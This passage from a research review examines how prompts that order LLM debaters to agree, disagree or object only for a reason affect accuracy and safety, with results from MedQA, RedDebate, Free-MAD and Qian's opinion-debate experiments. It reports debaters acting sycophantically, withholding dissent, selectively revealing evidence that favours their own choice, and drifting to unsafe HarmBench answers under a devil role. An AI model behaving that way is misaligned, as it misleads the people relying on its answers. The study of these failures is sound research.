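Multi-Persona's 15-point gain on 376 questions is about 56 more correct answers, which is far outside the margin of error and would be hard to attribute to chance. Society of Minds gained 5 points, or about 19 questions, which is within the margin of error for separate samples.

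Every setting was tested on the same 376 questions, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many questions had different results under the two settings. If 75 did, and the better setting did better on 47 of them and worse on 28, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. If the results differed on many more questions, the same 19-question gain would be weaker evidence.

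The best of several settings will look good partly by luck. Suppose someone tries eleven settings, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and all have the same true accuracy. If their errors on 376 questions were independent, the highest score would be about four points above the average. Using the same questions for every setting would make the effect smaller, but still large enough to cast doubt on a gain of five points. Smit and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, to save money, so they couldn't see how much the scores vary between runs. Two rows of their first results table list the same model and prompt for a single agent, but the scores are 51 and 49 percent.

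The arithmetic result needs even more caution. With 50 questions, each one counts for two percentage points, and two settings tested on separate samples would have to differ by about 20 points to be distinguishable from chance. A steady decline in accuracy as X rises would be more convincing than a difference between two particular settings. The reverse pattern is easier to believe because it agrees with what Liang and colleagues found on questions of this kind, but it is still not good evidence about which setting is best.

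### Does tuning on MedQA flatter the MedQA score?

Smit and colleagues describe the 376 questions as a subset of MedQA. If the full test included all of them, they made up 30 percent of it, and the reported score came partly from questions already used in choosing the setting.

The direct effect of this overlap is probably small. If luck in choosing the setting added four points on the 376 questions, it would add about 1.2 points to the score on all 1,273. Multi-Persona rose from 58 percent to above Medprompt's 65, a gain of more than seven points, so the overlap can't account for most of the improvement. It could still matter for a narrow lead over Medprompt. Scoring the other 897 questions separately would remove the problem.

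The overlap may also have been smaller. Smit and colleagues credit the 376 questions to MedAlpaca, a project that collected medical questions and built its own models, and some of those questions may not have been among the 1,273 in the test. There would then be less double counting, but the tuning would still have used questions from the same kind of exam. The result would show only that 90 percent agreement suits GPT-3.5 on US licensing questions, not that debaters should usually agree.

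Tuning also affects the comparison with other methods. The benchmark reports each system's best configuration, and most of these were chosen using the test questions themselves. The single agent and self-consistency benefited from this too, but the agreement experiment gave Multi-Persona an extra round of tuning on a new setting, aimed at its main weakness. Finding out whether debate is the better method would require similar effort on the alternatives, such as tuning the examples in a self-consistency prompt on the same 376 questions.

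### Why more stubborn debaters did better elsewhere

In apparent contradiction, Du and colleagues found that prompts that made debaters more "stubborn" led to longer debates and better final answers.

The two prompts from Du and colleagues differ by only a few words. One requests an updated response "Based off the opinion of other agents", while the other tells the debater to use those opinions "as additional advice". Debaters given the second wording took longer to agree, but the answer they agreed on was more often correct. Du and colleagues explain that the wording changes how much weight a debater gives its own output relative to the others'.

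This kind of stubbornness differs from opposition because a stubborn debater has worked out its own answer and gives it up less easily. If the others have the same answer, it has nothing to dispute. The opposing debater in Multi-Persona starts without an answer and has to reject whatever it reads, so telling it to agree more lets it accept a correct answer. Du and colleagues' debaters already have answers, and telling them to agree less helps them keep the correct ones.

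Du and colleagues also observed that when several copies of a model gave the same answer to a factual question, it was very hard to persuade one of them to change it, but when their answers differed, they quickly reached a consensus. A debater's resistance to persuasion is therefore some evidence of how well the model knows the fact, which suggests why keeping an answer could be useful. A prompt that makes every debater yield easily would discard that evidence, and so would a prompt that makes one of them object every time.

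Du and colleagues' debaters already agreed readily, and the advice wording made them slightly less agreeable. But Multi-Persona included an instruction to disagree, which the 90 percent prompt largely overrode. Both changes can improve accuracy if it is highest somewhere between giving in at once and objecting to everything.

The results could conflict only on Society of Minds, which both papers tested. Smit and colleagues' version already used the stubborn wording, asking debaters to use the other opinions "carefully as additional advice". Asking those debaters to agree more still raised accuracy by about 5 percent on the medical questions. The stubborn wording may have made debaters slightly too reluctant to agree on medical questions, or the gain may be partly luck.

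A difference between the tasks could also explain it. A debater can check a disputed sum by redoing it, so holding out until somebody finds the mistake is worthwhile. In a dispute over which drug causes a particular side effect, a debater that doesn't remember the fact has little to check, and following the majority may be its best option. This explanation is speculative, because neither paper tested both prompts on both kinds of question.

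Du and colleagues' evidence that stubbornness helps is also limited, since they used only 100 questions for most tasks. The stubborn wording may have improved answers by keeping debaters from abandoning correct ones before others had considered them, rather than by making the debates longer. If so, forcing agreeable debaters through more rounds would use more compute without the same benefit.

### Worded scales on newer models

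Newer studies have returned to the debate designs, but none appears to have retested the percentage prompt on models released in 2025 or 2026. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, tested Multi-Persona on newer models and varied the number of debaters and rounds for debate methods in general. Those changes did little to improve debate's results against simpler methods.

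Newer debaters still tend to agree when left to themselves, a tendency Du and colleagues tried to reduce in 2023. In the twelve-round debates of *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), 94 to 99 percent of groups that began with different answers ended up unanimous, compared with about 36 percent when the models reflected instead of debating. The consensus was often the answer two of the three debaters had started with, whether or not it was right.

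Yao and colleagues later tested the closest equivalent to the percentage prompt, a scale of eight prompts that range from independence to flattery. Level 1 tells the debater to put accuracy first, even if that means disagreeing. The middle levels ask it to look for common ground. Level 8 describes it as "a sycophantic assistant" that should please the other debaters, even if that means ignoring the facts. Each prompt describes behavior that a model can follow on a single question, unlike an instruction to agree a certain percentage of the time.

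They tried these levels in all combinations for pairs of debaters on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Two copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored between 81.98 and 83.87 percent across 45 combinations. With no instruction about agreement, the pair scored 83.62 percent. Out of 1,221 questions, the best combination got three more right than the uninstructed pair, and the worst got 20 fewer. Picking the best of 45 runs would produce a gain of three questions even if the prompts had no effect.

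Scores for a mixed pair, Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, varied more, from 78.95 to 82.06 percent, compared with 81.00 percent without an instruction. With the best combination, the pair answered 13 more questions correctly than it did without an instruction, and with the worst it answered 25 fewer. The largest difference between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 percentage points, for the same pair on a harder test of general knowledge.

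In these experiments, bad settings hurt results more than good settings improved them. In the worst combinations, both debaters were usually highly agreeable. The best combinations had lower agreement levels overall, but often paired an agreeable debater with a more independent one. The mixed pair did best on CommonsenseQA when both debaters were independent.

These results are compatible with the success of the 90 percent prompt, because the two scales cover different ranges. Multi-Persona's original prompt requires disagreement whatever the answer, while even level 1 of Yao and colleagues' scale only permits it, for the sake of accuracy. A debater told to agree 90 percent of the time may therefore behave more like a debater at one of the middle levels of Yao and colleagues' scale than like a flatterer.

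The worded scale has its own flaw because it changes two things at once. As the levels rise, the prompts ask for more agreement and place less emphasis on accuracy, until level 8 allows the debater to compromise the facts. That permission could cause some of the harm at the top of the scale. Yao and colleagues also turned off Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it replies, so their results may not hold for current models that reason this way by default.

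## How does an order to disagree differ from an instruction to object only for a reason?

The two instructions differ most when the other debater is right. Suppose one debater correctly answers $96 to the question about the coat. An opponent ordered to disagree still has to argue against $96, so it must dispute a correct step, quibble about wording or defend a wrong number. If the same model is told to object only for a reason, it can check the sum, find nothing wrong and agree.

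When the debaters share a mistake, though, a debater told to object only to errors may miss it and stay quiet. An order to always disagree doesn't depend on that debater recognising the mistake, but it does depend on the other debaters, or a judge, recognising bad objections.

### Rejecting answers whether or not they are right

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the bluntest orders to disagree. Its opposing debater, the "devil", must "Always disagree" with the debater assigned to it, "regardless of their correctness". The devil must point out flaws even if they are "minor or speculative", and keep opposing the other debater even if that debater's answers improve. The devil's counterpart, the "angel", supports whatever the debater wrote.

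The debates were meant to produce safe answers rather than correct ones. Three small models debated harmful requests from the HarmBench test over three rounds, and a classifier model, LlamaGuard, labelled every answer safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for two trios of models.

| Setting | Mistral, Llama and Phi | Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) |
|---|---|---|
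| One answer, no revision | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Each model revises alone | 32.9 | 37.0 |
| Debate without special roles | 28.8 | 34.7 |
| Debate with devil and angel | 24.9 | 36.4 |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0 | 28.9 |

Compared with debate without special roles, the devil and angel roles reduced unsafe answers by about four percentage points in the first trio and increased them by almost two in the second. On CoSafe, a test that uses indirect requests within a conversation, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 6.5 to 5.9 percent in the first trio and was nearly unchanged in the second, going from 6.8 to 6.9 percent.

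The devil-angel debates also turned more safe answers into unsafe ones than the other designs did. The prompt makes this likely, because when a debater refuses to help with a crime, the devil has to argue that refusing was a mistake. If the debater agrees to help, the same order makes the devil argue for the safe side. With the devil and angel, debaters in the second trio corrected unsafe answers in 14.0 percent of the steps from one round to the next, compared with 13.5 percent without them, but they still gave more unsafe answers overall.

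These results can't show the devil's effect on its own, because Asad and colleagues always paired it with an angel. The debater also faced two helpers with fixed roles, whereas in the ordinary debate all three models answered the request as equals. A cleaner comparison would keep the angel but tell the devil to object only to unsafe content.

The questioner, called the Socratic agent, did better in both trios. It asks for evidence and looks for hidden assumptions without having to take a side, so a debater with a good answer can reply to the question and keep its answer. The comparison isn't quite fair, since GPT-4o-mini played the questioner while the small models played the devil. But a weaker open model in GPT-4o-mini's place still improved safety.

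Researchers have also used devil's advocates to grade text. In *DEBATE* (2024), Kim, Kim and Yoon had one model instance score a piece of writing and another criticise the score. They reported that the resulting scores matched human ratings more closely than earlier automatic methods did on two tests, one of summaries and one of dialogue. Devil's advocates may be better suited to grading than to multiple-choice questions, because an unfair criticism might lower a score from 4 to 3, a smaller error than changing a correct answer to a wrong one.

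### Objecting only to a specific error

A much more demanding set of instructions appears in Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FREE-MAD*. After reading the others' answers, each debater has to:

1. List its own reasoning steps and conclusion.
2. Identify which debaters reasoned correctly and which made mistakes, and describe each mistake concretely.
3. Check whether it made similar mistakes itself.
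4. State whether it will change its answer, and why.

The prompt forbids using the majority's opinion as a reason. It also points out that the correct answer may not be among those given so far, which matters when every debater has made the same mistake.

These instructions let a debater agree with another and change its answer if the other is right, but they favour keeping its original answer. The debater must first find an error in its own reasoning, and if it can't tell whether the others are correct, it should "retain your own conclusion". The prompt also opens with a warning that "malicious agents" may be spreading wrong answers, which gives the debater a reason to distrust the others even when all of them are trying to help.

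Requiring a debater to name a specific error doesn't guarantee that the error is real. One published transcript concerns a problem with absurdly large numbers. Raymond was born 158,360 years before his cousin Samantha and had a son at the age of 248,911. Samantha is now 343,769, and the task is to find how many years ago the son was born. Raymond must be 502,129, so the answer is 253,218. The debater answers 94,858 because it leaves out the age gap between the cousins. It then works through the required steps and finds fault with another debater, even though it describes that debater as having added the missing 158,360 years. It declares its own reasoning correct and keeps its answer.

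The debater got this question wrong with the ordinary debate prompt too, answering 248,911. But the transcript shows how a conditional instruction can become almost unconditional. If a model wrongly believes it has found a mistake, it will attack a correct answer without being told to.

### How much of Free-MAD's gain comes from the prompt?

The method, Free-MAD, changes both the debate prompt and the way the program chooses the final answer. Cui and colleagues tested each change with and without the other. Most debates had four debaters and mixed a small, older model, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The one-round and two-round averages may not cover the same tests, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

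| Prompt | Final answer | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Majority vote | 54.06 | 62.71 |
| Conditional | Majority vote | 55.73 | 62.50 |
| Ordinary | Free-MAD's score | 61.41 | 69.17 |
| Conditional | Free-MAD's score | 64.43 | 70.42 |

With a majority vote, the conditional prompt gained 1.67 points after one round and lost 0.21 after two, a loss of one question out of 480 across six 80-question tests. With Free-MAD's score, the prompt gained about three points after one round and just over one after two. Replacing the vote with the score added 6.5 to 8.7 points, whichever prompt the debaters had.

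The average difference is small, but the differences on individual tests are larger. After two rounds with a majority vote, the conditional prompt got six more questions right than the ordinary prompt on one set of large-number arithmetic problems. It got four fewer right on each of two other tests, MATH500, a set of harder maths problems, and a set of cryptography questions. Cui and colleagues suggest that weaker models become rigid when a prompt discourages them from following others. That would do harm in a debate where a small model could have learned from a much larger one. With only 80 questions per test, though, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

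Most of the gain comes from the scoring rule. Every first answer earns 20 points. After one round of discussion, a debater that keeps its answer adds 10 points to it. A debater that changes its answer takes 12.5 points from the old one and gives 15 to the new one.

Cui and colleagues intend this rule to reward changes of mind, on the theory that debaters with a critical prompt change their answer only when they have found a better one. Over the whole debate, however, the rule gives more influence to debaters that don't change. A debater that keeps its answer contributes 30 points to it, while one that changes contributes only 15 to its new answer and leaves 7.5 with the old one.

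Suppose three of four debaters first answer $96 to the coat question and the fourth answers $100. During the discussion, one of the three is persuaded to switch to $100. A majority vote would now be tied two to two. Under the scoring rule, $96 gets 60 − 12.5 + 20 = 67.5 points and $100 gets 20 + 10 + 15 = 45, so $96, the correct answer, wins.

The score may therefore help mainly by bringing the first answers back into the count, which limits the damage from discussion. A plain vote over the first answers would do the same with less computation, but Cui and colleagues' only outside baseline was Du and colleagues' debate.

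### Requiring a ground for every claim

Another way to discourage empty objections is to make debaters support everything they write, including their agreement. The Grounded Debate Protocol in *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) does this for medical questions. Each reasoning step consists of a claim and a ground, which is a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline. In the debate round, each debater has to agree with, disagree with or extend specific claims by the others, and any disagreement needs its own ground.

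If the other side is right, a debater can agree and explain why. It may change its answer if another debater gives a more convincing reason or if it finds a factual error in its own reasoning. But under the prompt, it must not change its answer "simply because other agents disagree".

Wang and Yang mainly wanted to know whether debaters who agree on an answer also agree on the reasons for it. In their example, three debaters all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three incompatible accounts of how the drug works. To measure this, Wang and Yang compared the reasoning steps of debaters that chose the majority answer, using one model to detect contradictions and another to measure similarity in meaning.

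On 500 questions from MedQA, the medical exam benchmark Smit and colleagues also used, ordinary debate lowered the similarity of the debaters' reasoning from 0.801 to 0.787, while the protocol raised it from 0.835 to 0.912. Some of that increase could come from the shared format, but removing the labels from the text reduced the protocol's measured advantage by only 6 to 10 percent. On the second benchmark, MedThink-Bench, the protocol also brought the debaters' reasoning somewhat closer to steps written by medical experts.

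The protocol left more contradictions visible among debaters that agreed on the answer. After ordinary debate on MedQA, 3.5 percent of the matched steps contradicted each other, compared with 9.8 percent under the protocol. Part of this gap may exist because the researchers left out the 15.2 percent of questions on which ordinary debate produced no majority, which were probably harder.

None of this made the answers more accurate. Three debaters using Qwen 2.5 72B or Llama 3.3 70B gave these percentages of correct answers:

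| Test and model | Vote without debate | Ordinary debate | Grounded Debate Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Qwen (500 questions) | 83.8 | 84.2 | 81.4 |
| MedThink-Bench, Qwen (499 questions) | 41.5 | 41.5 | 39.1 |
| MedThink-Bench, Llama (100 questions) | 49.0 | 47.0 | 43.0 |

The comparison with ordinary debate isolates the effect of the new prompts. Accuracy was lower under the protocol in all three cases, by 2.8, 2.4 and 4.0 points. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Wang and Yang don't claim that the protocol improves accuracy. The results are compatible with no effect or a small loss, and they make a large gain on these questions unlikely.

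The protocol also combines several instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each one. For example, asking debaters for reasons might help them find errors, while the warning against changing answers might keep some of them from accepting a correction. Testing the protocol with and without that warning would help separate the two effects.

A third approach adapts the instructions during the debate. In *ConsensAgent* (2025), Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang describe a system that tries to reduce sycophancy by automatically revising the debaters' prompts based on how they interact. They reported higher accuracy than single models and other debate systems on six reasoning tests. Because the prompt can differ between debates, this result supports the revision procedure as a whole, not any particular wording.

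### When does withheld dissent prevent a correction?

Conditional objection is useless if debaters notice a disagreement and keep it to themselves. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a mathematical model to show how much silence a group can tolerate before a correct minority loses. The model treats each question as a choice between a right and a wrong answer and combines four behaviours:

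1. **Withholding.** A debater whose own answer differs from the majority it sees states the majority's answer instead, with probability c.
2. **Internalization.** A debater that does this then adopts the stated answer as its own, with probability a.
3. **Reconsideration.** A debater that states its own answer may think again if others disagree. The probability is ρ multiplied by the share of visible answers that differ from its own.
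4. **Correction.** A debater that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability r.

Here, a debater's "own answer" is the one it gives when it is told in a separate query that nobody else will see the reply. Mansuri and colleagues don't claim that this answer reveals what a language model really believes.

Now consider a large group in which almost everyone is wrong. Each of the few correct debaters sees a wrong majority. In one round, it withholds its answer and adopts the wrong one with probability ca. If it speaks up instead, two things can happen. The opposition may make it reconsider and move to the wrong answer, with probability ρ(1 − r). Its dissent may also make others reconsider, which on average brings ρr debaters to the right answer. The net gain from speaking up is

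γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1),

which they call the net correction rate. A correct debater speaks up with probability 1 − c, so each round multiplies the size of the correct minority by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The minority grows if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, or in other words if c is below the critical withholding rate

c* = γ/(γ + a).

Suppose ρ = 1, r = 0.8 and a = 0.5. Then γ = 0.6 and c* = 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. While the correct minority is small, it grows by 27 percent per round if debaters withhold 30 percent of the time (1 − 0.15 + 0.42 = 1.27) and shrinks by 28 percent per round if they withhold 80 percent of the time (1 − 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.72).

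Under the formula, a prompt to speak up will not always be enough. If a rises to 0.9, the critical rate falls to 0.4, because debaters that go along with the majority usually come to share its answer. If r is one half or less, reconsidering is no better than guessing, so γ is zero or negative and even complete openness won't let a small correct minority grow.

The threshold applies only when each debater sees at least three others. With a single opponent, as in Liang and colleagues' tit-for-tat debate, a debater has no majority to conform to.

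The model has no debater ordered to disagree, but adding one shows how unconditional opposition differs from openness. Suppose all the debaters agree on an answer, and one of the four replies that each debater sees comes from a devil's advocate. With ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, a quarter of the debaters reconsider. If the shared answer was wrong, 20 percent of all debaters move to the right one in that round. If it was right, 5 percent move to a wrong one. The order helps only if corrections outweigh spoiled answers, the same condition as in Liang and colleagues' arithmetic test, and here that requires the shared answer to be right less than 80 percent of the time. More generally, the order helps only if the debaters' shared answers are less reliable than their reconsidered ones. Telling everyone to be open, without adding a devil's advocate, would change nothing here because nobody has any dissent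 to withhold.

### Telling debaters not to withhold dissent

Mansuri and colleagues then tested three instructions on nine language models in August and September 2026. The main task was a hiring decision by a panel of five debaters, all copies of one model. A shared briefing listed three good findings about the weaker candidate and one about the stronger. Each debater also had private notes, and combining everyone's notes put the stronger candidate ahead. Only some debaters had enough notes to see this on their own, so in most of the tasks a majority of the panel initially favored the weaker candidate.

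Over three rounds, each debater recommended a candidate and could reveal one private note per round. The program separately asked for its private answer. The three conditions were:

- **Honesty.** "State your honest answer even when it contradicts everyone else." The instruction added that one correct dissenter was worth more to the team than agreement.
- **No instruction.** The prompt didn't mention agreement or dissent.
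- **Cohesion.** Debaters should defer to the group "unless you are certain it is wrong", and the prompt warned that contradicting the group was costly.

The honesty instruction requires an objection only when a debater privately disagrees with the majority. It is less demanding than Free-MAD's prompt because the debater doesn't have to identify anyone's mistake.

Debaters withheld dissent least under the honesty instruction, more with no instruction, and most under the cohesion instruction. The further a group's withholding rate was above the critical rate, the less the group gained from discussion compared with a vote over the first answers. Mansuri and colleagues conclude that telling debaters not to withhold dissent increases this gain. The same relationship between withholding and gain appeared on two other tests, HiddenBench and MedEInst, but was unclear on MuSiQue, a test of questions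 that require several facts. On MuSiQue, debaters facing dissent moved to wrong answers more often than to right ones, so the critical rate was zero.

A second experiment shows that the benefit of openness can be limited. Instead of relying on an instruction, the program replaced four models' public answers. When it made every debater state the visible majority's answer, discussion produced almost no gain. When it published every debater's private answer, the gain increased only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private, so they had no hidden disagreement to reveal.

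Internalization seems to be the larger obstacle for models that reason before answering. These models withheld less than the others, but their private answers often moved to the majority along with their public ones. They stayed above the critical rate even under the honesty instruction. When Mansuri and colleagues turned reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting, the net correction rate and the gain from discussion rose in all six models they tested this way. Reasoning models tended to reveal notes that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed the group to the right answer. A prompt that asks only for an honest answer doesn't address this, so designers might also need to ask for evidence against that answer.

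The researchers counted a debater as withholding whenever it stated the majority's answer after privately holding a different one in the previous round, so the count includes debaters that new evidence had persuaded in the meantime. The mathematical model underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority, because those recoveries happened when private evidence was revealed, which the model leaves out.

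Evidence also affected how often debaters dissented in the first place. The choice of test affected withholding about as much as the choice of instruction did. Debaters withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out one option, giving its holder a clear reason to object. They withheld most on MedEInst, where most private clues are neutral and even the decisive one looks weak compared with the shared description of the patient.

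## Do instructed opponents keep opposing, and do the others change their answers?

Language models disagree with a single message when the prompt tells them to. In the most direct test of this, telling one debater to disagree changed what both wrote but hardly changed the other's answer. It is less clear whether a debater keeps opposing over many rounds. In one recent study, two of six models given an adversarial role never voted against anything.

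### Friendly and hostile instructions

Qian's September 2026 experiment used 50 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. The questions included whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl, and whether it is good or bad that American ideas and customs are spreading. Each debater first answered alone, choosing an option and explaining its position in a paragraph. The debaters then replied to one another, for four turns in pairs or five turns in groups of three.

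Qian compared three groups: copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra; three GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol); and a mix of Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. All the models reasoned before each reply.

Qian set the tone of each turn before the debates began, and it could change from one turn to the next. On friendly turns, the debater was told to look for common ground and concede readily. On hostile turns, it was told to look for weaknesses in every position, including its own, and to agree only when "genuinely convinced after trying hard to refute". On neutral turns, it got no instruction about tone. A debater saw only the instruction for its current turn.

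Despite its name, the hostile instruction permits agreement, so it is closer to prompts that tell a debater to object only under certain conditions than to an order to disagree.

Debaters reported whether their agreement with a message was "strong", meaning they endorsed its central position overall, or "leaning", meaning they had serious reservations. They graded disagreement the same way. The other debaters saw the replies but not these labels.

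### What the debaters wrote

With no instruction about tone, the debaters strongly agreed with 64.7 to 92.4 percent of the messages they answered, depending on the group. Under the hostile instruction, strong agreement fell to between 9.5 and 19.3 percent. The table shows the percentages for pairs; groups of three gave similar results.

| Debaters | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Leaning agreement, hostile | Leaning disagreement, neutral | Leaning disagreement, hostile |
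|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Terra | 87.3 | 16.7 | 71.3 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| Luna, Terra, Sol | 69.7 | 19.3 | 57.7 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| Terra, Qwen, Inkling | 66.7 | 9.7 | 46.0 | 21.0 | 43.7 |

Copies of Terra mostly moved from strong to qualified agreement. Neither they nor pairs from the GPT-5.6 family disagreed more often with the hostile instruction than without it. The instruction increased disagreement only in the mixed pairs, where it roughly doubled.

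This result doesn't show that mixing models increases disagreement, because Qian didn't test copies of Qwen or copies of Inkling. These two models may follow a hostile instruction more literally than the GPT-5.6 models do. If so, two copies of Inkling might disagree just as much as a mixed pair.

Strong disagreement appeared in only 9 of 7,797 replies. Liang and colleagues' strongest prompt, which forbade agreement, had produced a disagreement level of 0.988 out of 1. The two measures differ, but the contrast suggests that debaters will agree when allowed to.

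Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a separate model, rated a sample of the replies without seeing the debater's own label, and chose the same label in 82 to 92 percent of cases. A human check of 50 of Gemini's ratings confirmed 43.

Some of the mismatches could change the results, though. For pairs of Terra copies, Gemini classified 27.7 percent of the replies labelled "leaning agreement" as strong agreement. In those replies, the debater reported serious reservations, but Gemini found only minor ones in the text. Applying that rate to the replies under the hostile instruction would raise strong agreement from 17 percent to about 36 percent.

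One exchange about university education shows that hostile debaters can argue without disagreeing about the question. Terra and Inkling both began by completely rejecting the idea that university matters more for boys, and both debated under the hostile instruction. Terra objected that university doesn't suit everyone and that calling it a fundamental right goes too far, but labelled its reply strong agreement. Inkling accepted both points and adjusted its reasons but kept its answer, describing its original stance as "fortified rather than weakened".

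### What the debaters answered

Few of these exchanges led to a new answer. Debaters switched options in 4.1 percent of sampled turns in pairs of Terra copies, 5.2 percent in pairs from the GPT-5.6 family and 4.8 percent in mixed pairs. Qian found that debaters' first and last answers matched in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of cases. Debaters did not change their answers more in longer debates among three than in debates between two.

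These figures include many turns on which the debaters already agreed and had no reason to move, so the turns after an objection are more informative. When one debater leaned towards disagreement and the other did the same in reply, the second switched options at most 3.1 percent of the time. When the second strongly agreed with the objection, it switched every time in the two GPT-5.6 groups and 55 percent of the time in mixed pairs. Such concessions were rare, with 55 in about 2,000 sampled turns.

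A debater can also concede without changing its answer. In 9 of the 20 concessions in the mixed pairs, the debater strongly agreed with a message that had pushed back against it but still gave the same answer.

Qian published one concession, drawn at random from those that changed an answer. The question was whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Terra had chosen "not a moral issue", reasoning that an orientation harms nobody. Inkling shared that view but argued that people usually take the question to be about gay people's lives and relationships, so the answer could sound evasive. Terra accepted this reading of the question and switched to "morally acceptable", though its moral view had hardly changed.

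Qian doesn't break down the figures for changed answers by tone, so they can't show whether hostile replies changed the other debater's answer more often than friendly ones did.

### Forcing a debater to disagree

A second experiment tested opposition more directly. Qian restarted the debates between mixed pairs from a chosen turn and privately instructed the debater about to reply to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The instruction applied only to that reply. The debater had to give concrete reasons, not just criticise the wording, and could not mention the instruction. The other debater, the recipient, then replied with no special instruction beyond its scheduled tone, and the debate stopped.

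There were 300 such cases, and Qian compared each with the original continuation of the same debate. The table gives percentages.

| Measure | Original debate | Forced opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing debater reports strong agreement | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Recipient reports strong agreement | 50.0 | 6.3 |
| Recipient leans towards disagreement | 25.7 | 76.0 |
| Recipient changes its option | 6.4 | 7.7 |
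| Recipient's written conclusion changes | 5.0 | 6.7 |

Every debater told to oppose did so, and the disagreement in their replies was often stronger than the labels indicated. Gemini rated more than half of the replies labelled "leaning disagreement" as strong disagreement.

The recipients also disagreed far more often, but they may have done so because they kept their answers, not because they picked up the opponents' hostility. In the original debates, half of the recipients strongly agreed with the message they received, and that message often supported what they already thought. When the message argued the opposite, a recipient that kept its answer had to disagree with it.

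The rise in changed options, from 6.4 to 7.7 percent, is about four cases in 300. If the cases were independent, the 95 percent margin would be roughly four points either way, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a rise of about five points. The cases came from only 50 questions, which makes the estimate less certain. Still, an effect on answers anywhere near as large as the effect on wording would have been obvious.

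Whether the recipients were right to stand firm depends on the argument they received. If both debaters think that university matters equally for boys and girls, the instruction to disagree forces one of them to defend the opposite view, and nobody would want the other to be persuaded. The experiment shows that invented opposition rarely changes these debaters' answers, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a good objection.

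These debaters seem much less likely to change their answers than those in earlier studies, where groups that started with different answers almost always ended in agreement. Several things could explain this. Qian's recipients faced one opposing message, while the debates in *Who Convinced Whom?* ran for twelve rounds. Training may also have made the models less likely to change their positions on topics such as equality than their answers to hard exam questions. Finally, debaters can't find arithmetic errors in their answers to opinion questions.

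Qian instead concludes that debaters rarely persuade one another because they all start from the same information. Terra changed its answer about homosexuality because Inkling brought up something missing from Terra's reasoning. Qian therefore recommends giving debaters different information or tools rather than relying on differences in behavior, but leaves testing this to future experiments.

### What the token probabilities add

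A debater could become less likely to choose an answer without changing it. For example, if an objection lowered its probability of choosing an option from 95 to 60 percent, it would still usually choose that option. Qian looked for such shifts in Qwen and Inkling, the two models in the mixed pairs whose output probabilities were available.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token as it writes. Qian gave the model the discussion so far, asked it to reply with the letter of one option and recorded the probability of each letter. Qian turned the model's reasoning off for these requests and made them outside the debate, so they could not influence what the debaters wrote.

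In the ordinary debates, the probability of the option a debater already held was very high and usually stayed high. Between consecutive turns, it rose on average from 92.1 to 95.5 percent for Qwen and from 96.3 to 96.9 percent for Inkling. On turns after the other debater had disagreed, it rose by 3.0 percentage points for Qwen and fell by 1.3 for Inkling.

Part of this stability comes from the debaters' own earlier words. Qwen's average probability for the option it went on to choose was 45.9 percent before it had given any answer in the discussion, and 93.0 percent once its answer was part of the text it was reading. For Inkling, the figures were 77.7 and 98.7 percent. Qian therefore left the readings taken before a debater's first answer out of the main results. But in the later readings, the debater's earlier answer is part of the text, so a high probability may partly reflect consistency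 with what the model has already written rather than how well its view survived the argument.

The second measurement is better controlled. Qian showed the model its own earlier position and asked how far it still agreed, on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). In one version, the model had just read the other debater's argument. In the other, it had read a filler sentence about a moderator noting the time, repeated until it was about as long as the argument. Any difference between the two ratings should come from the argument rather than from the extra text.

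Qwen's rating dropped after an objection. When both debaters leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's rating averaged 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. Its most likely rating moved from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 comparisons after an objection, but in only 1 of 87 after the other debater strongly agreed. Inkling's most likely rating stayed at "completely agree" in 44 of 52 comparisons after an objection.

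Forced opposition lowered Qwen's rating from 6.76 to 5.54, while the arguments in the original debates lowered it to 6.26. Inkling's rating fell less, from 6.99 to 6.79, compared with 6.89 in the original debates. Forced opposition also lowered the probability of the option each debater held, by 2.5 points for Qwen and 3.9 for Inkling. In the original debates, that probability had risen by 4.8 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Inkling.

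So the order had some effect on the recipients beyond their wording. Qwen endorsed its earlier paragraph less fully, but still mostly agreed with it and nearly always kept the same option. Since the paragraph included reasons as well as a conclusion, the lower rating may mean that Qwen accepted a criticism of one reason, as Inkling did in the debate about university, rather than that it moved towards the other answer.

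### Does the opposition last?

Qian's instruction applied to one reply, and the debate ended one reply later, so no debater had to defend an assigned position after hearing a good response to it. In the main experiment, the tone also often changed between a debater's turns. The results therefore don't show whether debaters keep opposing over many rounds. In Asad and colleagues' debates, however, the devil is instructed to keep objecting throughout.

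Yao and colleagues followed debates for five rounds, and their measures help distinguish debaters that give in from those that stand firm. The disagreement collapse rate counts both cases where a correct debater gives in and standoffs that never end.

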